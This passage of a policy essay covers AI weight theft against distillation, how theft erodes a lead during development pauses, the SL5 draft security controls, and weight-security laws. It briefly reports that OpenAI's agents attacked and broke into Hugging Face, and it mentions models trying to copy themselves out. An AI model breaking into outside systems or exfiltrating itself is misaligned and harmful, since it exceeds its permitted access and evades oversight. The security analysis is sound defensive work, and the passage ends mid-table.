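In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. By September 2026 the American government treated the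 practice as a security matter, and the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about it.

Anthropic's numbers come from its own logs, which outsiders can't inspect, and it competes with the companies it accused. The count of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the three developers' models improved. Moonshot and DeepSeek have strong research teams and might have produced good models anyway. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for about one percent of the exchanges, which is another reason for caution about how much they helped.

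If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 130 gigabytes of text, a twelfth of the size of Kimi K3's weights. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, this would cost $320,000. A limit on outgoing data can't stop this, because the data leaves in the answers that the developer sells to customers. The developer has to recognise the pattern of questions instead, which is harder when they are spread over thousands of accounts.

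The table compares what each method gives the person who uses it.

| | Distillation through customer accounts | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| How close the copy is | Approximate, and best on the subjects of the questions | Exact |
| Abilities that filters block | Mostly missing | Included |
| Unreleased models | Out of reach | Included if the thief can get to them |
| The original's trained refusals | Passed on only if the copier trains on them | Included, but easy to remove |
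| What the copier needs | A strong base model, and the staff and computers to train it | Computers to run the model |
| What the developer can do on noticing | Close the accounts, though it can't take back the answers | Close the route, though it can't take back the copy |

The row on filters matters most for AI safety. Someone who distils Claude Fable trains a new model on answers that have passed through Anthropic's filters, so the new model learns little directly about writing attacks on software. It may still become better at hacking, because it learns to program and to work through long tasks. Anthropic's filters don't limit what the new model's owner does with those skills, and the owner might publish its weights.

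### Whether distillation makes theft more or less attractive

For a company that wants a good commercial product, distillation is a fair substitute for theft. It carries less legal risk than a break-in, can be done from another country and gives the company a model it can sell or publish as its own. Such a company gains little from stealing weights it could never admit to having. Distillation may also help open-weight models catch up sooner, which would shorten the time a stolen closed model is worth more than a free one.

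Distillation should make little difference to how much intelligence services want the weights. They usually want something that distillation through an ordinary account will not provide, such as the hacking ability that Anthropic reserves for vetted defenders or a model that a developer has never released.

Theft and distillation can also support each other. Someone who steals the weights can see the full set of probabilities for every token and query the model as often as the hardware allows, without filters and without paying the developer. The thief could use these outputs to train a different model with many of the same abilities and no obvious connection to the original. A government could give the new model to its companies with less risk of exposing the theft. Stolen weights are therefore worth more to a country whose engineers are already good at distillation.

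Anthropic said in August 2026 that better defences against distillation make theft more attractive. This is most plausible where a company can ask a state for help. A company on its own that loses its accounts may simply have to do more of its own research. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff, and sped this up after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had allegedly trained R1 on ChatGPT's output. Stricter vetting of employees does nothing to stop customers from distilling a model by querying it, but it does make sense as preparation for attempted theft by a competitor that can no longer do so, or by that competitor's government.

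## Pausing or slowing development when a rival may hold the weights

A developer that stops training for three months gains time to test its models, repair its security and study how the models might go wrong. Everyone else gains time too if its rivals are far behind, because the most capable model in the world stays the same for those three months. But a rival that has a copy of the developer's newest weights can continue development from them, so the pause holds back only the more careful company.

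### What Anthropic promises when it is ahead

Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, but it kept some conditional promises in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first two promises in the table apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research. The last column is an inference, since the appendix doesn't discuss theft.

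| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Likely effect if a state steals the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise lapses once Anthropic believes it has lost its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary | The condition fails if the thief counts as a competitor |
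| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | None |

In the first situation, the delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The promise depends on security in two ways. A strong argument for a highly capable model would probably require security at about SL4, so weak security could force Anthropic to wait. It would also make theft of the model during the wait more likely, and a theft would end the lead and release Anthropic from its promise.

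The wording also makes the promise depend on what Anthropic believes. Anthropic may resume work if it discovers a theft, but if it never finds out, it keeps waiting while the thief moves ahead, which is the worst outcome for a company that paused in good faith. A suspected theft is harder to deal with. Theft by a state would probably go undetected, so Anthropic could seldom rule it out, and the policy doesn't define a "significant" lead or how sure the company must be that it still has one. A company eager to resume could cite the same doubts as one that was honestly worried, and outsiders would struggle to tell them apart. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

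The appendix could become relevant soon. One way for a model to cross the research threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, with further acceleration likely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. That is close to the threshold, though Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed it. The other condition, clear evidence that no competitor is close, looks much harder to meet while OpenAI is training models of similar ability, so the first promise may never apply, even without a theft.

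### How a theft changes the lead

A simple calculation shows how a pause and a theft combine. Suppose a leader is L months ahead of a rival and pauses for d months. Each month the rival makes r months of progress, measured at the leader's usual speed. The lead after the pause is then:

without theft: L − d·r

after a theft at the start of the pause: −d·r

The theft immediately brings the rival level with the leader, so any progress the rival makes during the pause puts it ahead. The table uses invented figures, with a nine-month lead and a three-month pause. It also shows what happens if the leader keeps working at its usual speed for those three months.

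| | Lead without theft | Lead after theft |
|---|---|---|
| Rival as fast as the leader (r = 1), leader pauses | 6 | −3 |
| Rival as fast as the leader (r = 1), no pause | 9 | 0 |
| Rival half as fast (r = 0.5), leader pauses | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Rival half as fast (r = 0.5), no pause | 10.5 | 1.5 |

The pause shortens the lead by three months in every case, and the theft shortens it by nine. Without a theft, the leader can pause for up to L/r months before the rival catches up, which is nine months if the rival is equally fast and eighteen if it is half as fast. A theft eliminates the lead, so the leader can't pause at all without falling behind.

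A nine-month lead is generous. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about three or four months in general ability, although developers may have unreleased models that are further ahead. A three-month pause would cut a four-month lead over an equally fast rival to one month, even if nobody stole anything.

### Limited chips and ageing models

The calculation assumes that stealing the weights closes the thief's entire gap with the leader. This overstates the leader's loss, because the thief still lacks the data, code and staff behind the model. If the theft closes only a share s of the gap, the lead after the pause is L(1 − s) − d·r. With a nine-month lead (L = 9), a three-month pause (d = 3) and an equally fast rival (r = 1), the leader stays ahead as long as the theft closes less than two-thirds of the gap.

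A thief's access to chips limits what it can do with a stolen model. Using the model for research means running thousands of copies, and training a successor takes far more computing power. In an essay about competition between the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies can build a commanding lead if governments tighten controls on advanced chips and stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. Chip controls would still slow a rival that had stolen a model, so they give a pause protection that a lead alone does not.

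But the stolen model might also make the rival faster. If the model does useful research and raises r from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader ends a three-month pause 2.25 months behind instead of 1.5. A rival with few chips would have to divide them between running the stolen model and training its own.

Stolen models also go out of date. Suppose the theft happened four months before the pause and the rival works at half the leader's speed. The leader has rebuilt a two-month lead by the time it pauses, and half a month of that lead remains when the pause ends. If the rival is equally fast, the leader never rebuilds its lead. A stolen model goes out of date only because the leader keeps making better ones, so a pause keeps it current for longer.

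The rival's speed may depend on the leader's. The essay *America First* considers the view that Chinese companies progress largely by training on the outputs of public American models. If so, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, even without a treaty. If a pause cut the rival's speed from 1 to 0.5, the leader would keep 7.5 months of its nine-month lead instead of 6. The essay presents this as speculation and notes that Chinese researchers also invented techniques that American laboratories now use. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models, which would be worth knowing before relying on the argument.

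A theft would weaken this effect, because the rival could distil the stolen model throughout the pause. The rival would eventually gain most of the benefit of distillation, but this might take longer than three months.

### Why insights are harder to protect

A pause in training usually doesn't stop research. Anthropic's staff, for example, continued their research while the company held back its next large training run in late 2026. Researchers may find better methods during a pause that their company isn't yet using, and a rival that learns of these methods can use them immediately.

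In RAND's second study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, six more than the earlier report listed for weights. The experts thought that spying through personal contact and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

Insights are harder to guard than weights, partly because they are spread across many files and people. Being short, widely useful and easy to explain makes an idea valuable, but also easy to steal. A limit on outgoing data doesn't stop someone from picking up an idea in conversation or from a glance at a colleague's screen.

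The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know a whole method. It becomes stricter from the second of the five insight security levels upwards.

| Insight security level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Ordinary good practice, with little burden on staff |
| 3 | Formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme, divided networks and checks on suppliers |
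| 4 and 5 | Isolated buildings shielded against leaking signals, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication |

Measures that protect a company's insights supplement weight security, but the company can choose a different level for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers want the weights more. That may be sensible in ordinary times, but during a pause it would leave a rival an easier way to catch up, by stealing the insights.

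If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as the study's figures suggest, a rival that stole all the algorithmic progress behind a nine-month lead could do as much with its chips as it previously could with roughly 2.2 times as many (2^(9/8)). Unlike stolen weights, the insights would help with every model the rival trained afterwards, but the benefit would take longer to appear because it would still have to do the training.

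The top two security levels would change how a research company works, and some of their measures may need a government's help. Buildings, vetting and supplier checks take years to prepare, so a company that expects to need them for a pause has to start well beforehand.

### Amodei's waiting period

The most specific slowdown proposal of 2026 came in September from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for slower progress because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because agents at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make their models safer.

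Amodei followed this in November with principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He instead proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment.

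A wait of this kind is much milder than a pause, because researchers carry on with the previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI might develop. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's own estimates. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The two analyses give similar delays, well short of a year or two, but their agreement adds little because both rely on the same group's modelling.

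Several critics want a longer wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait almost laughably short. But a longer wait depends more on weight security, because someone who stole the new model on the day its training ended could use it for research immediately, while its developer held back.

In the earlier example of a limit on outgoing data, a thief needed about 42 days to copy a one-terabyte model. A 14-day wait would end long before the copy was complete. With a 60-day wait, the thief would have the model for 18 days before the developer began using it for research, and with a 90-day wait, for 48 days. A faster connection or a smaller file would give the thief more time with the model. The developer could use the wait to keep the weights on fewer machines, but Anthropic's promise covers only research into more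 capable models, so the company could still use the new model for other work, which would put copies on more servers.

Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment that covers security whenever a developer starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally. He also wants the government to be able to block training or use that poses an unacceptable risk. A regulator with that power could make a developer fix its security before training a model worth stealing. The proposal as Lifland quotes it doesn't tie the length of the wait to the developer's security, though it would let an agency lengthen it substantially.

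Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and will wait longer if its safety and security aren't good enough by then. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

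That number is a poor measure of how much harder the company is to break into, because thousands of minor faults may matter less than one serious one. But the example does show that a pause can reduce the risk of theft, which the calculation above treats as fixed. The pause may also slow progress very little. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If the delay set Anthropic back three days, and a theft would erase a lead of nine months, the delay would need to reduce the risk of theft by only about one percentage point to save more time than it lost, on average.

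Another of Amodei's proposals makes security harder. He wants every leading developer to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to do this. Outsiders can check a promise to slow down only if they can see what the company is training. But each evaluator is one more person who may learn algorithmic insights, and RAND advises letting fewer people know them. The access is probably still worth granting, since a handful of evaluators adds little to the risk from thousands of staff, but they would need the same vetting and monitoring as employees.

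Amodei responds to worries about China partly by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take precautions. He also argues that it has further ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both arguments in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A theft of model weights could wipe out the lead in a day, but it would not give China more chips, so the second argument could still hold.

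### Agreements between states

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *America First* argues that even people who don't want an immediate slowdown should support building such tools before they are needed. If the tools track only the companies that train large models, they could miss an intelligence service that runs a stolen one.

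Anthropic had made a similar suggestion the month before. According to Scientific American, the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI that would require all the leading laboratories to take part and would be loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

If both sides really stop, r falls to zero during the pause. The leader in the example then keeps its nine-month lead if there was no theft. If there was one, the two are level, but the pause no longer lets the rival overtake. If the rival cheats a little and progresses at a fifth of normal speed, it ends a three-month pause 0.6 months ahead after a theft. The leader could probably accept that, and might prefer it to the extra danger of racing.

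An agreement matters even more for long pauses. Lifland thinks the world needs many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race. The calculation supports his view that a deal is needed. If a leader with a nine-month lead pauses alone for three years and its rival is equally fast, it ends up 27 months behind if its weights are not stolen and 36 months behind if they are. Weight security hardly changes the conclusion, because the leader falls more than two years behind in either case. Security matters most for pauses shorter than the lead.

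Theft would still matter under an agreement. Criminals or a government outside the agreement could steal a model. If the agreement broke down, a party that had secretly copied the other's best model would start with an equally good one instead of nine months behind, which would make leaving more tempting. Inspectors might find it easier to detect a new training run, which needs a huge data centre, than a stolen model that a government runs on a few servers. But a government using the stolen model for large-scale research would need many more chips and would be easier to catch.

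An inspector who can see enough of a data centre to verify a pause may also see things that help a spy. The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a slowdown by one side alone doesn't work and reviews ways to verify a joint one. Some of these methods don't need the other side's cooperation, and they seem safer for weight security because no foreign inspector has to enter the building. Amodei puts coordination with authoritarian governments last among his three steps and warns that compliance is hard to verify. He welcomes American moves towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could help after an accident, but neither government is likely to use it to report its own theft.

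### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the best-known description of model weight theft during an AI race, is a fictional scenario meant as a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, and by that autumn the Chinese project is only about two months behind. OpenBrain then finds signs that a later model is working against it, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. The main argument for continuing is that OpenBrain's lead is so small. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee continues development and AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

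February 2027 is two months away, so it is too early to tell whether this part of the forecast is right. No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known. The scenario described the security of leading AI companies fairly well. In it, OpenBrain is at SL2 in early 2026 and working towards SL3. The outside reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

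Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimate is right, AI's acceleration of AI research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50 percent chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. All of the forecasters now expect this in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. If China's interest in American weights grows with the models' capabilities, a theft like the one in the scenario could also come early.

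The story is useful because it connects the theft to a later decision. The company loses one model in February and recovers some of its lead, but the theft still limits what it can do about a different model eight months later. A single story can't show how likely a theft is, even if each step is plausible.

### Whether the risk of theft justifies racing

A company or government could argue against any slowdown by saying that a rival could always have stolen the model in secret, so no pause is safe. This would be hard to answer with evidence, because nobody can prove that a theft hasn't happened.

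This would be one version of a larger argument about a race with China, which some critics reject. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

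These questions apply to theft as well. A government with a stolen copy of the best model may still have fewer chips, fewer engineers who understand the model and less experience using it. Someone who wants to keep racing because of a possible theft should explain what the thief could do with a few months' advantage, not just say that it would have one.

Racing is also a poor response to theft. If intruders are still in the network, they can copy each new model, so working faster gives the leader no advantage. Suppose the rival's own research is half as fast as the leader's. If the leader keeps working for three months and the intruders copy the result, both sides end up with a model three months more advanced. If the leader pauses instead, the rival advances only a month and a half on its own. The rival is then ahead, but the most capable model in the world is less advanced than if the leader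 had kept working.

People will disagree about which of these is worse. Amodei most wants to keep authoritarian states from getting powerful AI first, so he would probably object to letting the rival take the lead. Häggström and Lifland worry more about AI that nobody can control, whoever builds it, so they have more reason to accept a temporary disadvantage. Both sides should want the company to find the intruders before it trains another model, because until then the thief can take each new model too.

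## The SL5 standard and the laws on weight security

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, the security level meant to stop a top-priority state operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., March 2026) is a first draft of what reaching it would take. Compliance is voluntary. Several governments have passed or proposed laws on weight security, but these require much less than the draft does. Most require companies to describe their protections and report thefts.

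### A draft standard for 2028 or 2029

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started in March 2025 and wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The group had about 40 members that May, according to a talk by Thiergart (2025), *Security*. Its technical side alone now has 100, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, a deputy head of security at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, with a note that these people don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

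The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which many high-security organisations already use. The draft lists 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk, and explains what SL5 adds to each, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what else it would have to do.

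These 43 are only the controls that take years to prepare, and later versions will add many more. A company can install monitoring software in weeks, but it can't easily shield a finished building to stop radio signals from leaking out. Chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory. Vetting staff for the most sensitive jobs also takes a long time. The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they already have the buildings, chips and vetted staff.

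The design has two layers. The outer layer is a research and training network with no internet connection. The inner layer consists of "weight enclaves", small groups of machines that hold the weights. Each enclave is in a single building.

### Five controls and the attacks they answer

The control most specific to AI is a limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Anthropic already uses a similar limit. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should hold even if an undetected intruder controls the software.

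The draft lets each developer choose how fast data can leave the enclave. If a developer wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take two years, the enclave could send out about 16 kilobytes a second, or roughly 4,000 tokens of text. At 50 tokens a second per copy, about 80 copies of the model could work at once, or about 800 if nine-tenths of the text is private reasoning that stays inside the enclave. Eight hundred copies might be enough for a research group, but automated research could involve thousands. The draft suggests that the strongest model could write plans for experiments, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

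The two-person rule addresses bribery, blackmail and planted job candidates. Two authorised people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be from the highest of five vetting tiers. Two must also be present in the secure areas at all times. A state with years to prepare might recruit both, so rotating the pairs helps.

A third group of controls protects the weights from the server around the AI chips. An attacker who takes over an ordinary server may be able to read the memory of the chips attached to it. Under the draft, the chip blocks this access, decrypts the weights only internally and runs only code that carries an approved digital signature. Current products don't fully provide this protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for some of it, and commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine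 permitted operations into one that leaks data, which current chips can't prevent.

Shielding is meant to protect against attackers who never enter the network. Electronics give off faint signals, and someone nearby with the right equipment can use them to learn what a machine is processing. The draft calls for shielded rooms without wireless devices, and for racks that weaken the signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

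The fifth control guards against a compromised supplier. Data sent between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw or hidden back door in one doesn't expose the data.

### What the controls would cost

The draft puts no price on these measures. The available estimates are of time, such as RAND's 2024 guess of about five years.

Research would slow down. Staff inside an enclave couldn't just write a few lines of code and run them, because all code must first pass tests and be signed. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, since large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted drives.

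Developers would also lose sales, because the public can't reach any part of the SL5 network. A company that kept a model there couldn't sell access to it, or sell a filtered version with the same weights, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable and Mythos. Thiergart and colleagues expect lost sales to matter less as models' value shifts to research inside the company. But the company decides which models need SL5, and it has an obvious reason to exclude a profitable one.

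Fewer people would have access. Everyone who uses the network would have to work in a secure area, and anyone outside the top vetting tier would need a constant escort. A developer would have to either employ many escorts or clear a large share of its researchers to the highest level, which would make the levels less useful. People in sensitive jobs would have to report foreign contacts and travel, undergo new checks every 13 to 18 months and, at the top tier, accept restrictions after they leave. The draft doesn't settle how to screen people who aren't US citizens, or whether privacy law in California, where many of these companies are, permits the monitoring.

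Companies would also depend more on government. Private background checks can't match a government's, and only government bodies and their contractors can get the best encryption devices. Because a government could refuse to grant clearances, it would have some say over who works on the most capable models.

The least discussed drawback of these rules is the power they would give to people inside the company. A small group would control a model that hardly anyone else could examine, in a building that the company's own security chief had certified. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, but under this draft most evaluators would need an escort. Monitoring for disgruntled staff could also expose someone preparing to report wrongdoing. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which Anthropic's June 2026 proposal includes, would matter more in such a company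 than it does now.

### Whether anyone could keep a state out

In an online exchange about this goal, an AI safety researcher defined it as an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years. "Top priority" meant one of the three cyberattacks China cared about most that year. The researcher considered this roughly equivalent to SL5 and thought developers might soon need something stronger.

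The goal is demanding, but it still leaves the attacker a 5 to 11 percent chance of success each year. It also covers only one attacker. If three equally capable states tried independently, the chance of all three failing over two years would be 51 to 73 percent.

A critic who had worked in formal security replied that no measures, including RAND's, would achieve this, short of not creating the model. The critic doubted that anyone could protect a file in constant use for two years against such an effort, and said RAND had left out many standard spying techniques. Security levels also tend to measure how well an organisation enforces its policy, and the policy may be wrong.

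The critic also argued that when organisations are told that only one measure will give them the security they say they want, they tend to refuse it, adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent. The critic expected companies to do this with isolated networks and strict control of suppliers, and saw an early sign of it in RAND's wording, which allowed limited outside connections to a "completely isolated" network.

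The 2026 draft is stricter on that point because it bans outside connections altogether. Elsewhere it looks like the sort of substitute the critic had in mind. A private questionnaire modelled on the government's form replaces a security clearance, and a company officer certifies the building instead of an intelligence agency. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether private vetting can ever be enough, whether long-distance links can withstand attack by a state, and whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data.

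The critic's doubt about 80 percent seems reasonable. Nobody has shown publicly that a system like this has held out for two years against such an operation, and if one had failed, the public might never hear of it. But the measures could still be useful even if they fell well short of the goal. If they cut the chance of theft from 80 to 50 percent, expected harm would fall from 5.0 to 3.5, using the earlier invented figures of 1 unit of harm with safeguards and 6 after a theft.

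### Automated research may come first

The draft's main use case is a developer close to automating AI research. It cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and Amodei's remark in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its successor by itself, a range that ends in January 2028. Anthropic has since said that AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027. If these forecasts are right, the first model that needs SL5 could exist one or two years before any developer reaches SL5. Kokotajlo's estimate in August, a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028, leaves only slightly more time.

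A developer can do some of this before new buildings are ready. It could limit outgoing data, require two people for every operation on the weights and run only signed code near them. It could also keep its best research model off the machines that serve customers, which would mean fewer copies but less revenue. It should order the chips and buildings now, because every month of delay pushes back the earliest date it could reach SL5.

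Standards for the intermediate steps are being developed. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that NIST has also published draft recommendations for AI data centres, in response to the Trump administration's call for high-security standards. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort, which could help with the parts that companies can't do alone.

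If the developer is able to build the model before the security is ready, it can delay training the model, delay using it for research, or continue and accept the risk. Under its current policy, Anthropic could continue and explain why.

### California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the act requires them to publish risk frameworks and report safety incidents. The largest developers must explain in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. In the European Union, the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can use a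 voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

| | Duty on weight security | Deadline for reporting a theft | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish and follow a framework that covers it | 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
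| Code of Practice, EU | State which attackers the security should stop, and take suitable measures | 5 days | None in the Code; under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The condition about death or injury makes SB 53 weak on theft. If a state copies a model and quietly uses it for research, nobody is hurt at first, so the developer wouldn't have to report the theft. The New York State Senate's bill text defines safety incidents more broadly, including theft, accidental release and even the "escape" of weights if they clearly increase the risk of critical harm. The governor later negotiated amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law, so the Senate text is an unreliable guide to the final version.

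The EU Code is the only one of the three that requires a developer to list the attackers it defends against. The list must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, so a developer that expects a state to attack should arguably list that state. But the Code doesn't explicitly require protection against states, and its minimum is close to RAND's OC3 class.

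The Code also exempts some models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws on the Code, applies the security measures only to models at least as capable as the best open-weight model. This is reasonable, because there is little reason to steal a model when a better one can be downloaded. But open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, so the measures may stop applying to a model within half a year of its release. If the comparison is based on general ability, it could exempt a model that is still much better at hacking than any open-weight model.

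Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will, from January 2027, require large developers to adopt safeguards against weight theft and tampering. This goes a little further than California's requirement to describe safeguards, though much depends on how strong the safeguards must be.

The American fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. For a developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.02 percent of revenue, while the European maximum would be $150 million, or 3 percent.

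### Anthropic's proposal and the federal bills

In its June 2026 framework for governments, Anthropic argues that a model isn't safe if someone can steal it, and names state attackers as a threat. The framework would require developers to have a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise" that covers the weights, the training systems and partners' access. Developers would hire people to attack their defences and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness the attacks revealed. They would have to report a theft within 15 days, even if no one had been hurt, and fines would rise with global revenue.

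Anthropic doesn't say which attackers a given model's security would have to stop. Its own policy recommends roughly SL4 for models past certain thresholds, so it could have proposed making that level a legal requirement. The framework also includes ways to block the release of dangerous models, but these depend mainly on whether evaluations are missing or inadequate and on the risk of the model as deployed, so it isn't clear that poor security alone would be enough.

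The most detailed federal bill is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which six members from both parties introduced in July. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their weights, and pay for an independent audit every year. They would also have to report any unauthorised access to the weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Fines would be up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a failure that lasts a year could bring fines of up to $365 million.

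Under the bill, a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The bill itself doesn't require a particular security level, but the official could. The bill also forbids large developers to build or run a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, which covers only the company's identity, owners and contacts.

The government could also suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk from how a developer stores a model, so weak security might qualify. But an order would bind only the developer, not someone who had stolen the model. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on these subjects, and is aimed at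 the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one of the bill's sponsors wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

Other bills deal with parts of the problem:

- The American AI Security Act would have the NSA examine powerful models before release. Mills describes a review of what a model could do in an attacker's hands, with no test of how well the developer guards it.
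- The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* covers evidence that someone has taken the weights, and also signs that a model is trying to copy itself out.
- A June bill that Cybersecurity Dive describes would have Congress's audit office examine how well developers protect their weights. An audit like this could provide better evidence than the disputed reviews reported in December.
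- Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a power to order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.
- A 2025 bill would bar release unless the developer joined an Energy Department testing programme and handed over its weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would then have a copy to protect as well.

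President Trump's executive order of June 2026 takes the opposite approach, setting up voluntary cooperation on security and ruling out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department imposed the export licence requirement that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos and Fable. Mills calls it the first use of export controls on model weights. The department acted because the models' safeguards could be bypassed, and the licence controlled who could receive the models.

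### RAND's models of compliance

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that such a system needs a capable authority, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. It then compared four options for AI.

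| Option | Who has to take part | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
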